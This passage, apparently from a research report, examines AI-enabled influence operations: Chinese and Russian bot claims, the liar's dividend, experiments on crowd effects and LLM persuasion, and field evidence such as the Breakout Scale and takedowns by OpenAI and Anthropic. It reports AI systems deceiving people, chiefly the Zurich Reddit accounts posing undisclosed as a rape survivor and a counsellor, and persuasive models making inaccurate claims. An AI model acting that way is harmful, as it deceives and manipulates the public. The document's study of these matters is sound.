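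Foreign accounts were posting about the subject too. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) described "Indiana Life", a Facebook page with 44,000 followers that repeatedly warned of harm to the state. The operators of that page and a similar one, "Kansas Life", were in Bangladesh. People who run pages like these may simply want advertising income, as did those behind many of the networks that Facebook described in 2018 and 2020. The operators' location shows that the pages' names are misleading, but it doesn't show that China is paying for the pages.

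OpenAI provided firmer evidence on 10 June. It had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and used ChatGPT to produce comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X posted these with links to genuine news stories about an electricity auction. Many Americans already shared the complaint about bills, and much of the supporting material was real, but the operation misrepresented who was speaking and how many of them there were.

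Most of the posts OpenAI identified got little or no visible response. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest of six levels on the Breakout Scale, which describes how far a campaign has spread. "This was not a case of an influence operation creating a debate," said Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations.

On 27 August X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200, or one in a thousand, had posted about American AI and energy policy. X gave no figures for the posts' reach and didn't explain what the other accounts were doing. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* noted these gaps, yet its headline described the posts' audience as "thousands of followers".

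Darren Linvill of Clemson University then searched an archive of suspended accounts for a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he found at least 59 of the 200 accounts, none with any engagement, and 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. Linvill called the affair a "non-story". The accounts he did not find may have drawn more engagement, but X has not published evidence that they did. X's own announcement had 3.2 million views by 1 September.

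OpenAI had listed the same hashtag in June. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta thinks the two companies were probably describing some of the same network. If so, people who cite the announcements as two separate Chinese campaigns are counting part of the same network twice. The posts Linvill found are also unlikely to have caused the rise in opposition, because X had suspended the accounts months before the Annenberg survey recorded the increase.

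### How politicians used the findings

Republican politicians had called for investigations before either company published anything. In early June Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House energy committee, asked the FBI and two presidential advisers to brief him on whether they had evidence of Chinese influence. This was a reasonable question that allowed for the answer to be no. The day after OpenAI's report, IANS's *US Senator seeks probe into China-linked AI campaign* (2026) reported that Senator Tom Cotton wanted the Justice Department to investigate a network that he said was undermining American AI infrastructure. *Blanche urged to investigate alleged foreign influence in fight against data centers* (Mizell, 2026) reported that other Republicans made a similar request to the acting attorney general in July.

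X's announcement added a much larger number to the accusation. DiResta writes that politicians turned 200 accounts within a bigger network into a claim that 200,000 accounts were manufacturing opposition. Axios headlined its story about roughly 200 accounts *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). By late September, two House committee chairmen had alleged that the Chinese Communist Party was using American charities as well as social media, and had urged the tax authorities to investigate (Nomani and Mizell, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*, 2026). On 3 December, Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to look into Chinese links to a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland (Zimmermann, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links*, 2026).

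Neither OpenAI nor X found that China had paid an American group, and fake accounts on X are not evidence of how a charity is funded. Investigators may still find such payments. Experts who spoke to WIRED for *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* were sceptical of the funding claims and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

Most of those making the accusation had something to gain from it. O'Leary had a project to build. OpenAI needs data centres, and it was also a target, because accounts connected to a second Chinese campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. X belongs to Elon Musk, whose AI business runs some of the largest data centres in the world. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, especially about attribution, which outsiders can't easily verify. They also make OpenAI's admission that the campaign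 had failed more believable, since reporting a success would have served its interests better. Opponents of data centres also have an interest in treating the small Chinese campaign as if it didn't exist.

None of this affects whether data centres raise electricity bills. A resident who says they do is making a claim her council can check against auction prices and utility accounts. If the council ignores her because a fake account in China posted the same claim, that account has helped silence a real person, even though nobody read its post.

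### Seeing bots among one's opponents

People are bad at telling bots from humans, partly because their politics affect their judgement. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (2021), Yan, Yang and colleagues asked 656 people to decide whether Twitter profiles with political personas belonged to bots or humans. Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans. In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!* (2021), Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues also found that participants were more likely to take a profile for a bot if it disagreed with them. Both experiments predate accounts run by modern language models, which write more convincingly. Readers therefore have fewer reliable clues now and may rely even more on whether they like the opinion. Automated detectors make mistakes too, so a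 high "bot score" doesn't prove that an account is a bot.

This kind of suspicion helped a theory about Russian accounts become popular in October 2026. Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X soon claimed that accounts supporting Donald Trump, the Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and Reform UK had gone quiet, implying that Russians had been running them from the damaged buildings. Six of these posts drew 6.3 million views. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* tested the claims against Graphika's own records of online political communities.

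On Sunday 11 October, Graphika counted 40,365 posts from 1,022 accounts in communities around the AfD, 4% fewer posts than the 42,040 it had counted from 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities named in the posts had lost its active accounts or its most frequent posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

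The chart that people shared most often as proof showed a real collapse, but in automated traffic from Yandex's network, which is mostly the company's search engine collecting web pages. One post with 674,000 views put Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which contained no data about the party. A Czech member of the European Parliament shared a different, unsourced chart that showed AfD activity falling by 56%, and the newspaper Le Parisien repeated his claim.

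Graphika sells monitoring of influence operations, so it had little commercial reason to play down a Russian one. Its figures refute the claim that these communities fell silent. They can't rule out Russian accounts in the communities, because an operator could run those accounts from servers that no drone had hit.

### Denying the truth and boasting of success

Once people know that fakes are common, a guilty person can dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes* (2019). PRISONBREAK's fake video of the explosion at Evin Prison could help an official deny that the strikes killed anyone, since the official can point to a proven forgery.

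Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. These denials won back more support than saying nothing or apologising when participants had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. The researchers ran the experiments before realistic AI video became easy to make, so video may offer less protection against such denials now.

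Some operators also want people to overestimate them. Facebook has used the term "perception hacking" for attempts to make people believe that manipulation is everywhere, whether or not it is. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2018, a website claiming to speak for Russia's Internet Research Agency boasted of controlling the result and published a list of Instagram accounts, most of which Facebook had already blocked. Publishing the list could still make Americans doubt the election, even though the operators could no longer use the blocked accounts to persuade anyone.

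Exposure can also help a contractor keep its clients. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation, studied leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm that cloned Western news sites. In *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024), he writes that the firm presented Western alarm about its work as proof of success. A contractor can do this more easily when investigators announce how many accounts they found but not how many people saw the posts. If X had published the audience for the 200 accounts, their operators and American politicians would have found it harder to make them look powerful.

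## Do apparent majorities and automated arguments change minds? Experiments

A crowd of fake accounts might frighten people into keeping quiet, as the spiral of silence theory predicts, or it might change what they believe. Readers may treat the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it, or the fake accounts may simply make good arguments. If readers are persuaded by numbers, a hundred accounts repeating a dull slogan are enough, and a platform that removes ninety of them has solved much of the problem. But a single account might be enough if its arguments are what persuade readers.

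Outside an experiment, someone who backs a popular cause may be following the crowd or may just have the same tastes as everyone else. Experiments can help to separate these explanations because researchers choose at random who sees what.

### Songs and up-votes

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

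In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose alone. The same song could do well in one world and badly in another. Both effects grew when the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others.

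Those counts were accurate, but in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the popularity ranking for some of 12,207 visitors, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs recovered. This resembles the earlier example of a ranking system, in which fake likes most helped a post that was already close to succeeding.

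In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested something closer to public debate than downloading free songs, which requires no commitment and has no correct answer. Over five months, on a news site similar to Reddit, they gave some of 101,281 comments one false up-vote, gave others one false down-vote, and left the rest alone. MIT News reports that the next person to see a falsely up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it. If 50 out of every 1,000 people would normally have done so, about 66 would after the false vote. The falsely up-voted comments ended up with average ratings 25% higher than the others.

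The false vote might have attracted different voters, such as people who like everything, without changing anyone's opinion of the comment. Taylor (2013) reports in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the team found little sign of this. More people voted, but the same kinds of people also voted more favourably.

False down-votes had no lasting effect on average, because some readers added their own down-votes while others voted the comment back up. This is mildly reassuring about campaigns to bury a critic's posts, provided readers can still see a post after its rating falls. For unknown reasons, the effect of false up-votes appeared in discussions of politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those about economics or technology. Duncan Watts, who worked on the music experiments, told MIT News that the asymmetry between up-votes and down-votes might come from a friendly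 atmosphere on that site.

Muchnik and colleagues needed only one fake vote per comment, so even a very small operation could do the same. However, they measured what people thought of a comment, not of its subject. A reader who up-votes a witty remark about a tax may not have changed their view of the tax.

Fake approval might also influence its recipients by encouraging them to say more of what an operator wants to hear. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users a symbolic award worth a dollar, from an account that either looked human or identified itself as a bot. Each award came with a reason, such as the user's clear logic or a win in a lottery. Across 2,442 contributions, the awards did not make people write more than a control group that received none. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make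 recipients write slightly less, but this may be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. They avoided political forums, where praise from one's own side may matter more.

### Outnumbered by AI agents

Recent experiments have put people in groups with language models. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed one factual claim and one question of values with three AI agents in a group chat. Participants rated their opinion from -50 to +50 at the start and again during four rounds of discussion. For some, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For a third group, the agents started with the same split, but the two supportive agents switched sides, one in the third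 round and the other in the fourth.

On factual claims, people who faced unanimous opposition changed their ratings sooner and by more than those who watched the agents change sides gradually. The difference was between 0.68 and 1.06 standard deviations, depending on the round. If the scores follow a bell curve, 75% to 86% of the people who faced unanimous opposition moved further than the average person in the gradual group. On questions of values, people moved less and less consistently.

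It makes sense that people were swayed more on questions of fact than on questions of value. As with the neighbours and the dam, other people's agreement is evidence of whether a claim is true, but little evidence of what somebody ought to value. The three agents all ran on GPT-4o, however, so they were hardly independent judges, and participants probably trusted their agreement too much.

These large effect sizes include movement in either direction, even away from the agents' position. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the difference between unanimous and gradual opposition narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.052). When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held more firmly to their original view. A campaign with a hundred accounts repeating one slogan would run the same risk, which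 gives operators a reason to pay for varied wording.

The experiment also doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of opponents from the effect of their arguments. Three opponents give more reasons than one does, so a participant who changes her mind may have been persuaded by the number of opponents, by a good argument, or by both.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, used a task that involved little argument. Members of a group described the same abstract shape to randomly chosen partners for 40 rounds, and the researchers measured how similar their descriptions became. In all-human groups, final similarity averaged 0.695. It was 8.0% higher when AI agents made up an eighth of the group, 23.1% lower when they made up a third, and 14.5% lower when they made up half. When agents made up three-quarters of the group, similarity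 recovered to 0.725, but these groups adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, in terms of triangles and squares, whereas all-human groups saw things like a sitting rabbit.

The agents had an advantage that human newcomers wouldn't have. Since they all ran on the same model, they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. Agents contributed 61% of the words in the final shared vocabulary in groups where they made up one-third of the members. People initially resisted phrases they thought came from an AI but accepted them as they became common.

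The agents were not campaigning for anything, and the participants had no political or moral stake in whether a shape looked like a rabbit. The groups were also small. Three agents made up an eighth of a group, and when agents made up three-quarters, only six members were people. The experiment is good evidence that a large bloc of similar agents can set the terms a group uses. A campaign might benefit from getting a forum to call a tax a "levy" or a "theft", but it would need a far larger share of the forum than most operators can control.

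The experiment in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a debate because it asked whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In a network that was half AI, opinions ended up closer together than in an all-human one, and the sceptical answers disappeared. But the researchers ran each network only once, and they asked people which answer their group would accept rather than what they themselves believed.

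### Simulated crowds

Computer simulations often produce more alarming results than experiments with people. Most represent an opinion as a number, such as +1 for yes and -1 for no, and use a rule to update it when simulated people meet, as Starnini, Baumann and colleagues explain in *Opinion dynamics* (2026). The choice of rule can determine the simulation's result.

Suppose 1,000 people oppose a new bypass and ten bots support it. In each round, every person copies the opinion of one account picked at random from all 1,010, while the bots never change. On average, the number of opponents falls by about 1% a round, so half the people support the bypass after about 70 rounds, and eventually all of them do. A single bot would produce the same result more slowly.

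Now suppose 90 of the 1,000 people oppose the bypass as stubbornly as the bots support it. In the long run, the share of the other 910 who support the bypass will average B/(B + S), where B is the number of bots and S the number of stubborn opponents. That is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. The number of persuadable people does not affect this average.

A more realistic change is to give everybody some judgement of their own. If all 1,000 people copy someone only half the time and otherwise return to their original opinion, support for the bots' opinion levels off at about 1%, whereas in the first version the ten bots win over everyone. Whether a few bots can tip a whole simulated society therefore depends heavily on how easily its people abandon their original opinions.

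Newer simulations replace these rules with language models that play members of the public. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 such agents the opinions of real Reddit users and added 80 campaign agents that argued against the majority. Compared with simulations without the campaign, opposition to capitalism rose by 33.2 percentage points, opposition to abortion by 12.5, and opposition to feminism by only half a point.

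In the abortion debate, adding 5 or 20 campaign agents had no detectable effect, but adding 40, or one in six of all participants, did. Adding 80 that posted only every eighth round had little effect. In a smaller group of 50, where every member saw the campaign's posts, a single agent raised opposition from about 10% to 43%. This suggests that visibility matters more than the number of accounts, and that a campaign may need many accounts mainly because each one reaches few people.

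In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) tested in August whether a campaign's influence depends on how many accounts post for it. Twelve agents playing ordinary users saw five posts a round, one of which came from a campaign. In one version, a single account wrote all the campaign's posts, and in another, four accounts divided the posts among them. Users saw campaign posts equally often in both versions.

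With the same exposure, four accounts had no reliable advantage over one. On a scale from -3 to +3, they moved opinion 0.06 further than the single account with one set of models and 0.04 less with a set of larger ones, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. But no user saw more than one campaign post at a time, so none faced an apparent majority. The study therefore tests the narrower question of whether spreading a message across several names makes it more persuasive, not whether people follow a crowd.

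Language models may also be poor stand-ins for the public. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that they were. Researchers asked people for their opinion on a topic, showed them three comments from others and asked again. They then gave language models each person's profile, original opinion and the comments, and had them predict the person's response. On average, the real people's opinions barely changed, shifting slightly towards more balanced positions. If simulated people change their minds more readily than real ones, simulations will exaggerate how much a campaign can change opinions.

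### Arguments written by AI

The evidence that AI can write a persuasive argument is much stronger. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took articles from real covert campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones making the same claims. Among the Americans surveyed, 24.4% of those who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's versions. Some of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border, so many readers probably had no existing opinion to change.

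According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. Such comparisons are most useful when they measure people's opinions before and after reading, or against a control group, because readers can think more highly of a message without changing their attitude to the policy, as *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) points out.

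*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) is the largest study of AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the models raised it by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The average can rise by that much if everyone becomes a little less hostile to a position, so the result doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

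Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuaded people more than a written message. Reading 200 words by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and talking to the same model moved them by another 3.6. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. Hackenburg's team had enough participants to detect fairly small differences, which may explain part of the disagreement.

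The most effective technique was telling the model to give facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values were less effective. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point on average, which suggests that operators who profile millions of voters may gain little from it in this kind of conversation.

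More persuasive models were often less accurate. When researchers told a version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that combining the best techniques would move opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate. But falsehood itself doesn't seem to have persuaded people, and telling one model to make up its evidence did not increase its effect. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," said David Rand, one of the researchers, in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025).

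An operator doesn't need a leading model either. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model write at least 12 drafts of each reply, then used a second model trained on earlier conversations to choose the most persuasive one. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o used without this selection step.

Opinions about candidates are harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in Nature, put the shift toward the favoured candidate at two to three points out of 100, which is more than a typical political advertisement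 achieves. The shift was larger among people who initially opposed the model's candidate than among those who already agreed with it. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, where fewer people had firm loyalties, the effect exceeded ten points.

By 2026, AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI moved people by 12.9 points immediately after a text conversation, compared with 7.3 for human experts. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots arguing for immigration had about one and a half times the effect of a short video of a human advocate. The second comparison is less fair to the human, who spoke for at most a minute and couldn't reply to objections.

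Much of the change wears off. About 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later in Hackenburg's study, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin's. When participants in the comparison with human experts were contacted again in September 2026, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human experts' effect had fallen to 0.4 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. In a related test comparing AI with professional fundraisers, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

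A lasting two-point shift is still valuable to a campaign in a close election. But these experiments mostly show the effect of argument, since participants talked to one model and saw no apparent majority. A covert campaign would also use disguise, which most of these studies did not test.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI-written arguments change minds, without telling the people involved. From November 2024 to March 2025 they ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and no one seems to have noticed that an AI was writing them.

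Some comments were generic arguments. For others, a second model read the poster's previous messages and guessed their age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the model writing the reply could tailor it to them. A third kind imitated comments that had done well in the forum. According to a draft the researchers shared, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the generic comments earned deltas 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the imitations 9%. Human commenters earned them about 3% of the time.

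The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and nobody had agreed to take part. The accounts invented experiences to win arguments. One posed as a male rape survivor, another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and another as a trauma counsellor. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators also said that the team had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee, which had approved a different plan.

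The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it, that society needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be, and that asking for consent would have made the experiment impossible. They were right that people behave differently when they know an AI is trying to persuade them, so a study with willing participants can't fully answer the same question. But they could have tested undisclosed AI arguments without false testimony, such as that of an invented rape survivor. They could also have asked the moderators for permission first, though the moderators might well have refused.

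Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

The false identities were an ethical problem, and they also make the results harder to interpret. The results don't show whether a poster who gave a delta to the supposed trauma counsellor found the argument convincing or deferred to someone who seemed to know the subject from experience. The comparison with human commenters is also imprecise, because the researchers didn't assign posts at random to a human or a machine, and many of the humans may have made little effort. The experiment does show that AI accounts can pass as people for months in a forum whose members read arguments closely. It probably overstates how persuasive they would be elsewhere, since everyone who starts a discussion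 in this forum has asked to hear the other side.

### Attention, rivals and time

Most people in these experiments had a reason to pay attention, usually a fee. The Hackenburg team says this is perhaps the most important limit on its findings, because it is unclear how many people would choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a machine. Suppose a conversation moves people by ten points, but only one in a hundred who see an account's posts stays for a full conversation. The average effect on the account's audience is then a tenth of a point, or about 0.04 points a month later if 40% of the effect lasts. A written post that moves its readers by 6.9 points would have a larger average effect, about a third of a point, if one person in twenty read it properly.

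*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) shows how much attention matters to persuasion. For eight weeks, the researchers had an AI assistant slip arguments about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, into people's ordinary use of it. They tried to make the arguments as frequent as possible while keeping them subtle, but the effects were modest. In a separate survey experiment, a single open conversation on the subject moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 64th. The effects of the stealth arguments may have been modest because few of the participants' everyday conversations gave the assistant a chance to raise the subject. The assistant's model and instructions may also have made it less persuasive.

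Participants in most of the persuasion studies also heard only one side. In an election, a voter who talks to a pro-Harris chatbot may see a Trump advertisement an hour later. Lin's team found that chatbots could move people towards either candidate, so two equally good campaigns with the same reach might largely cancel each other out. A campaign that floods a discussion or drives its critics away would face less competition, so the effects of its arguments might be closer to those seen in the laboratory.

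Some differences between the experiments and real campaigns could make the laboratory results too low. Participants in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, and people who think they are talking to a neighbour may be less guarded. Salganik and colleagues thought that social influence was probably far stronger in real markets than on their music site, where visitors couldn't talk to each other. A real campaign can also repeat its messages for months, whereas Lee and Lee's participants spent about half an hour on the whole experiment. Repetition might offset the drift back towards earlier opinions, or people might get bored and scroll past. A one-month follow-up after a single conversation can't show which would happen.

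## Do real campaigns change public opinion? Field evidence

An AI model can change people's minds in a laboratory, where they have agreed to read what it writes. The fifth premise is that real campaigns do comparable damage on a scale that matters. To test it, researchers have to trace a campaign from what it published to who saw it and how it affected them.

### From output to effect

Output is the easiest of these to count but the least useful for estimating the others. The French advertising agency's fake news sites published thousands of articles that hardly anyone responded to. Reach is harder to measure because only the platform has data on who saw a post, and operators have reason to exaggerate their reach.

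Even a reliable count of how many people saw a campaign does not show that it changed their views. Suppose 60% of the people who saw a campaign's posts oppose a fuel tax, compared with 45% of everyone else. If 58% of those viewers already opposed the tax before the campaign, their opposition rose by two points, not fifteen. If a jump in petrol prices that week also raised opposition by two points among people who never saw the posts, the campaign probably had no effect on its viewers' opinions.

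SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) therefore treats platform metrics as intermediate evidence. It argues that a rigorous assessment has to compare people's behaviour with what they would probably have done without the campaign. Few studies of real campaigns come close to meeting that standard.

### Six networks and 705,864 tweets

On 26 October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers the posts of six fake networks aimed at the American midterm elections, three of which it had connected to China and three to Iran. DiResta, who worked on the analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes that the networks produced 705,864 tweets, of which 592,333 (84%) got no likes. Real Americans still dominated the conversations that the networks were trying to enter.

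People read many posts without liking them, so a tweet with no likes may still have had readers. A few successful posts can also account for most of a campaign's audience, and the most popular tweet in this collection drew 31,303 engagements. But as DiResta puts it, "Evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*," and anyone who judged these networks by their output would have greatly overestimated them.

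These were also networks that Twitter had caught. Better-disguised networks may have escaped detection and reached more people. This problem affects almost all the evidence on reach.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often have to judge a campaign within days, long before anyone can measure a change in opinion. Ben Nimmo, now at OpenAI, designed the Breakout Scale for this purpose in 2020. It grades an operation by where its material has spread. The table gives the definitions from Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*, with examples that Anthropic and OpenAI rated in 2026.

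| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The Kenyan tweets praising a minister |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The French agency's fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms | The invented news for rural Bangladeshis |
| Four | Mainstream media | The Russian-run radio material in the Central African Republic |
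| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | A Russian operation in Latin America |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | |

The scale's main advantage is that two investigators looking at the same posts should reach roughly the same rating. Brookings describes it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in the targets' behaviour. The scale therefore can't show whether anyone believed the material.

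The categories don't measure audience size either. A video that ten million people in many communities watch on a single platform belongs in Category Two, while an article that one small newspaper reprints for 500 readers could reach Category Four. The scale is based on the assumption that spreading to new communities and media is a sign of success, which is often but not always true.

Some campaigns don't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale used to rate campaigns suits operations that try to go viral. It proposes also assessing private conversations between people and AI, and how established fake personas have become in a community. The network linked to the People's Mojahedin impersonated an activist and profiled dozens of people inside Iran, and Anthropic rated it only Category Two. Its videos never went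 viral, but that matters little to people whose arrest histories and political views it recorded.

### Planted stories and mass comments

OpenAI's two cases of October 2026 are unusually good evidence about reach because one of the operators tried two methods at once. In the campaign OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", Iranian operators planted articles by invented journalists and also mass-produced social media comments. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

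Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the comments got few likes, views or replies, while one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. Most of those followers probably never saw the articles. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a fake author appeared on Daily Kos, an American news site, but the author posted in a community section that anybody can join. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors and has since removed their author pages.

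The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was nicknamed after Mia Clark, the invented head of a research centre. The centre claimed to study relations between India and Latin America, and it employed local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. They also forged "leaked" documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

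The operators reported that in May 2026 they sent schools in Lima an email that appeared to come from the regional education authority. It told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian newspaper reported that one school held such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's admirers. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had ever given.

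If the email caused the school event, the operators changed what real people did, an effect that hasn't been shown for most campaigns. Nobody has measured whether Peruvians or Poles now think worse of Ukraine. Resentment of Bandera in Poland is much older than the email, and the politician may have needed little encouragement. OpenAI also found that the operators claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so claims in the operators' reports are poor evidence unless outsiders can confirm them.

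These ratings are weak evidence that AI has made campaigns more powerful. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* reported that OpenAI's first five published cases, in May 2024, all rated Category Two or lower, but five cases are too few to establish a trend. The Dark Clark operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, not to produce the campaign's material, and the forged email and the front organisation are old methods.

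AI seems to have mattered more to the Iranian campaign. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who examined the data-centre accounts, told NPR that AI helped the operators write English convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years ago. The material therefore appeared in outlets that already had readers.

Anthropic found that state broadcasters gave campaigns their widest real reach, which fits the same pattern. But an established channel doesn't guarantee a large audience for each item. One draft that Anthropic matched to published material had appeared as a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

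Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could help operators produce more material and translate it better, but that they would still struggle without a credible way to get it to people.

### Russian accounts and American voters

The most thorough study of a real campaign's effect examines the one Russia's Internet Research Agency ran in 2016. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the election year. They identified which of the agency's posts could have appeared in each person's feed, then compared the opinions of people with more and less exposure.

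About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure. Exposure was heaviest among people who strongly identified as Republicans, most of whom were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four of the agency's posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

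The study covers only accounts that Twitter had identified, and it leaves out Facebook and Instagram, where the agency was also active. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people read the posts. Most of the exposure fell on about 15 of the 1,500 people, or 1%, which makes it very hard to learn what heavy exposure does.

Bail, Guay and colleagues reached a similar result in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact* (2020). They surveyed 1,239 Republican and Democratic Twitter users twice in late 2017, about a month apart, and used Twitter's own records to identify those who had interacted with the agency's accounts. They found no substantial effect on six measures of political attitudes and behaviour. The users who interacted with the accounts tended to be politically engaged already and surrounded by others who agreed with them, so there may have been little room for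 their attitudes or behaviour to change.

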